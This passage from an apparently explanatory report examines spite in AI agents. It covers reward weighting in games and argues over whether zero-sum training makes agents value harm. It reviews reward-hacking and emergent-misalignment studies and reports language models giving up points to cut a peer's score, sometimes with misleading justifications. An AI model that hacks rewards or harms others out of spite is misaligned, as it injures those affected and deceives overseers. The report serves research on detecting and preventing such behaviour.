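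A weight can also make agents easy to exploit. Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and adds *w* times its partner's points to its own. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating gives 5*w* and defecting gives 1 + *w*, so the agent cooperates once *w* is above 0.25. Against a partner that always cooperates, cooperating gives 3 + 3*w* and defecting gives 5, so the agent cooperates only when *w* is above 0.67. At any weight in between, the agent cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators.

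Penalising only losses below a baseline works better. Suppose each partner's baseline is what it would earn over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, and the agent loses 0.7 points for each point the partner falls below it. An agent that always defects against a cooperator earns 500 points but leaves the partner 300 below its baseline, so it scores 290, less than the 300 it would get by cooperating. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat still earns 99 with no penalty, while always cooperating earns nothing.

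None of this helps in a constant-sum game, where adding the background return only shrinks the reward for winning, until at some weight *w* the agent is indifferent between winning and losing. In the eight-player match, that weight is one third. Below it, the agent's best strategy does not change, so a designer who wants less harm has to change the game.

### Whether useful harm becomes a goal

Macé and colleagues also apply their "direct proxy" argument to zero-sum games, and suggest that training on many of them could make agents spiteful in general. In such games, an agent that wants points and an agent that wants its opponent to lose points behave alike and receive the same reward. Training can't favour either goal, so the result depends on which is easier to learn. The argument applies equally to frozen opponents, since it concerns only what the agent does to its opponent.

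The opposing view is that an agent can learn when harm is useful without coming to value it. An agent that follows a rule such as "attack when it raises my score" gets as much reward in training as one that wishes to harm, but it stops attacking when attacks no longer raise its score. Macé and colleagues are unsure how an AI's goals depend on its training. They say it would count against their concern if networks trained at length in mixed-motive games never learned to represent whether others' preferences were satisfied.

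The nearest evidence comes from language models that learned other kinds of bad behaviour, and it is mixed. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to behave badly on a narrow task also behaved badly on unrelated ones. Reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grading, is closer to useful harm because the model discovers it by seeking reward. Anthropic found in 2025 that models that learned to hack rewards in coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere, as Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned many hacks and showed almost no other misalignment. Its explanation is that the models had learned strategies tied to particular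 contexts, with only a slight drive to use them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, ran a more direct experiment on whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games makes models spiteful, but has not published the results. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists the work as unpublished, and its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) doesn't include it among the year's publications. A related project with a grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation studies whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal such as spite in reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour consistent with that goal.

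The organisation's *Model Persona Research Agenda* gives a reason to expect language models to differ from agents that start with random parameters. Language models learn from human text which traits tend to occur together. If training rewards one trait, such as cruelty to opponents, the model may also adopt the traits that tend to accompany it. The agenda adds that this account probably fits instruction-following training better than it fits reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

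A designer can test for a lasting goal by changing the reward for harm and the action that causes it. After training in a constant-sum game, the agent moves to the orchard, where draining a neighbour loses the agent a point and gains it nothing. If it still drains its neighbours, the designer swaps the drain button with the blank one. An agent with a fixed habit will keep pressing the old button, while one whose goal is the victim's loss should find the new one. The designer also needs to compare the agent with others that learned similar skills without opponents, because any agent may press odd buttons in an unfamiliar game.

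The same idea suggests a way to prevent spite. Some training matches could include an option to drain another agent's points that makes the user lose a point and gain nothing. An agent that wants points would then no longer receive the same reward as one that wants others to lose them.

### Measurements on language models

The point-allocation game in *neuralFOMO*, mentioned earlier as a test of envy, offers a model four options. After its first choice, the model hears whether it is slightly or far ahead or behind, then sees one of four possible choices by the peer, and may change its own choice each time. This makes 16 cases for each of 56 pairings of models, or 896 conversations, and the study repeated them with three sets of payoffs. One set was:

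| Option | Model's points | Peer's points | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | +2 |
| D | −3 | −5 | +2 |

Option A is best for both the model and its peer. Compared with A, option B gives the model 1 point less and the peer 5 points less, which puts the model ahead. Options C and D hurt both without increasing the model's lead, so a wish to be ahead can't explain why a model would prefer either of them to B.

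Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time with these payoffs. This lowered their own score by 12.5% of its possible range and the peer's by 42%, yet they explained the choice as good for both sides. Mistral Small also reliably chose B, although the study describes it as cooperative. Llama 4 Maverick was the most destructive. With another set of payoffs, it switched to options that heavily reduced the peer's score, even when they also lowered its own. In one conversation, a Qwen model gave up 4 points to lower its peer's score after the peer made an aggressive choice.

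These choices show that models sometimes give up some of their own points to reduce another's score. But the prompt describes a 100-point evaluation and tells the model how it stands against its peer, so a model may reasonably conclude that its relative score matters. The study's "self-first" measure also needs careful interpretation, because it rises when a model gives up its own points. A designer who used the game before and after training would do better to remove the evaluation from the prompt and count how often the model chooses C or D.

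Other studies find that such behaviour varies with the model and the wording. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had models contribute to a shared fund and pay to punish each other. Some punished the most generous contributors in the first round, before anyone had punished them, so they could not have been retaliating for earlier punishment, as people who do this may be. A model with 32 billion parameters instead tended to punish low contributors. Changes in wording strongly affected whom the models punished.

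The size of the payoffs can also affect how models behave. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with ten payoff scales and five languages. Multiplying every payoff by the same factor does not change the incentives, but it changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. When no payoff was above 1, all five cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. To measure spite, a designer therefore needs several prompt wordings and payoff scales, and should use the same ones before and after training.

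The rules of a contest also affect hostility. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models competed in debates, and a fair judge made them less aggressive. Increasing the group from 4 to 10 models made little difference. This fits the view that much of the hostility depends on which behaviour the models predict will win, though they may just be imitating how people argue in such settings.

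### What behaviour can't show about motives

An agent may accept a loss to harm another because it dislikes the other's success, because it wants to deter future attacks, or because it misunderstands the game. *Outraged AI* (2025) gives models a choice that resembles a spite test. A model sees one player divide 30 points with another and may give up as many as 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. A model that gives up points only when the division is unfair is enforcing a norm, but it would seem spiteful if the test counted these sacrifices without considering the divisions.

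Self-reports of motives aren't reliable, even from people. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, only 56% of participants who acted spitefully reported it accurately, compared with 72% of those who acted altruistically. The rest may have been confused or wanted to hide what they did, and the researchers think intentional spite may have been rarer than the 8% they observed. Language models' reports are no more reliable. In *neuralFOMO*, Gemini 2.0 Flash called being outperformed "infuriating" on one questionnaire and rated itself the most modestly of all the models on another.

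Good behaviour in a test is also limited evidence that agents aren't spiteful, because Macé and colleagues' definition of spite covers agents that are spiteful only under some conditions. Their example is agents that keep the peace by threatening to punish any defection for ever. If nobody defects in training, the agents never carry out the threat, so training never penalises its harshness, and a test with peaceful partners wouldn't reveal it. The designer has to include partners that defect once and then cooperate, and measure how long the agents keep harming them after the harm has stopped being useful.
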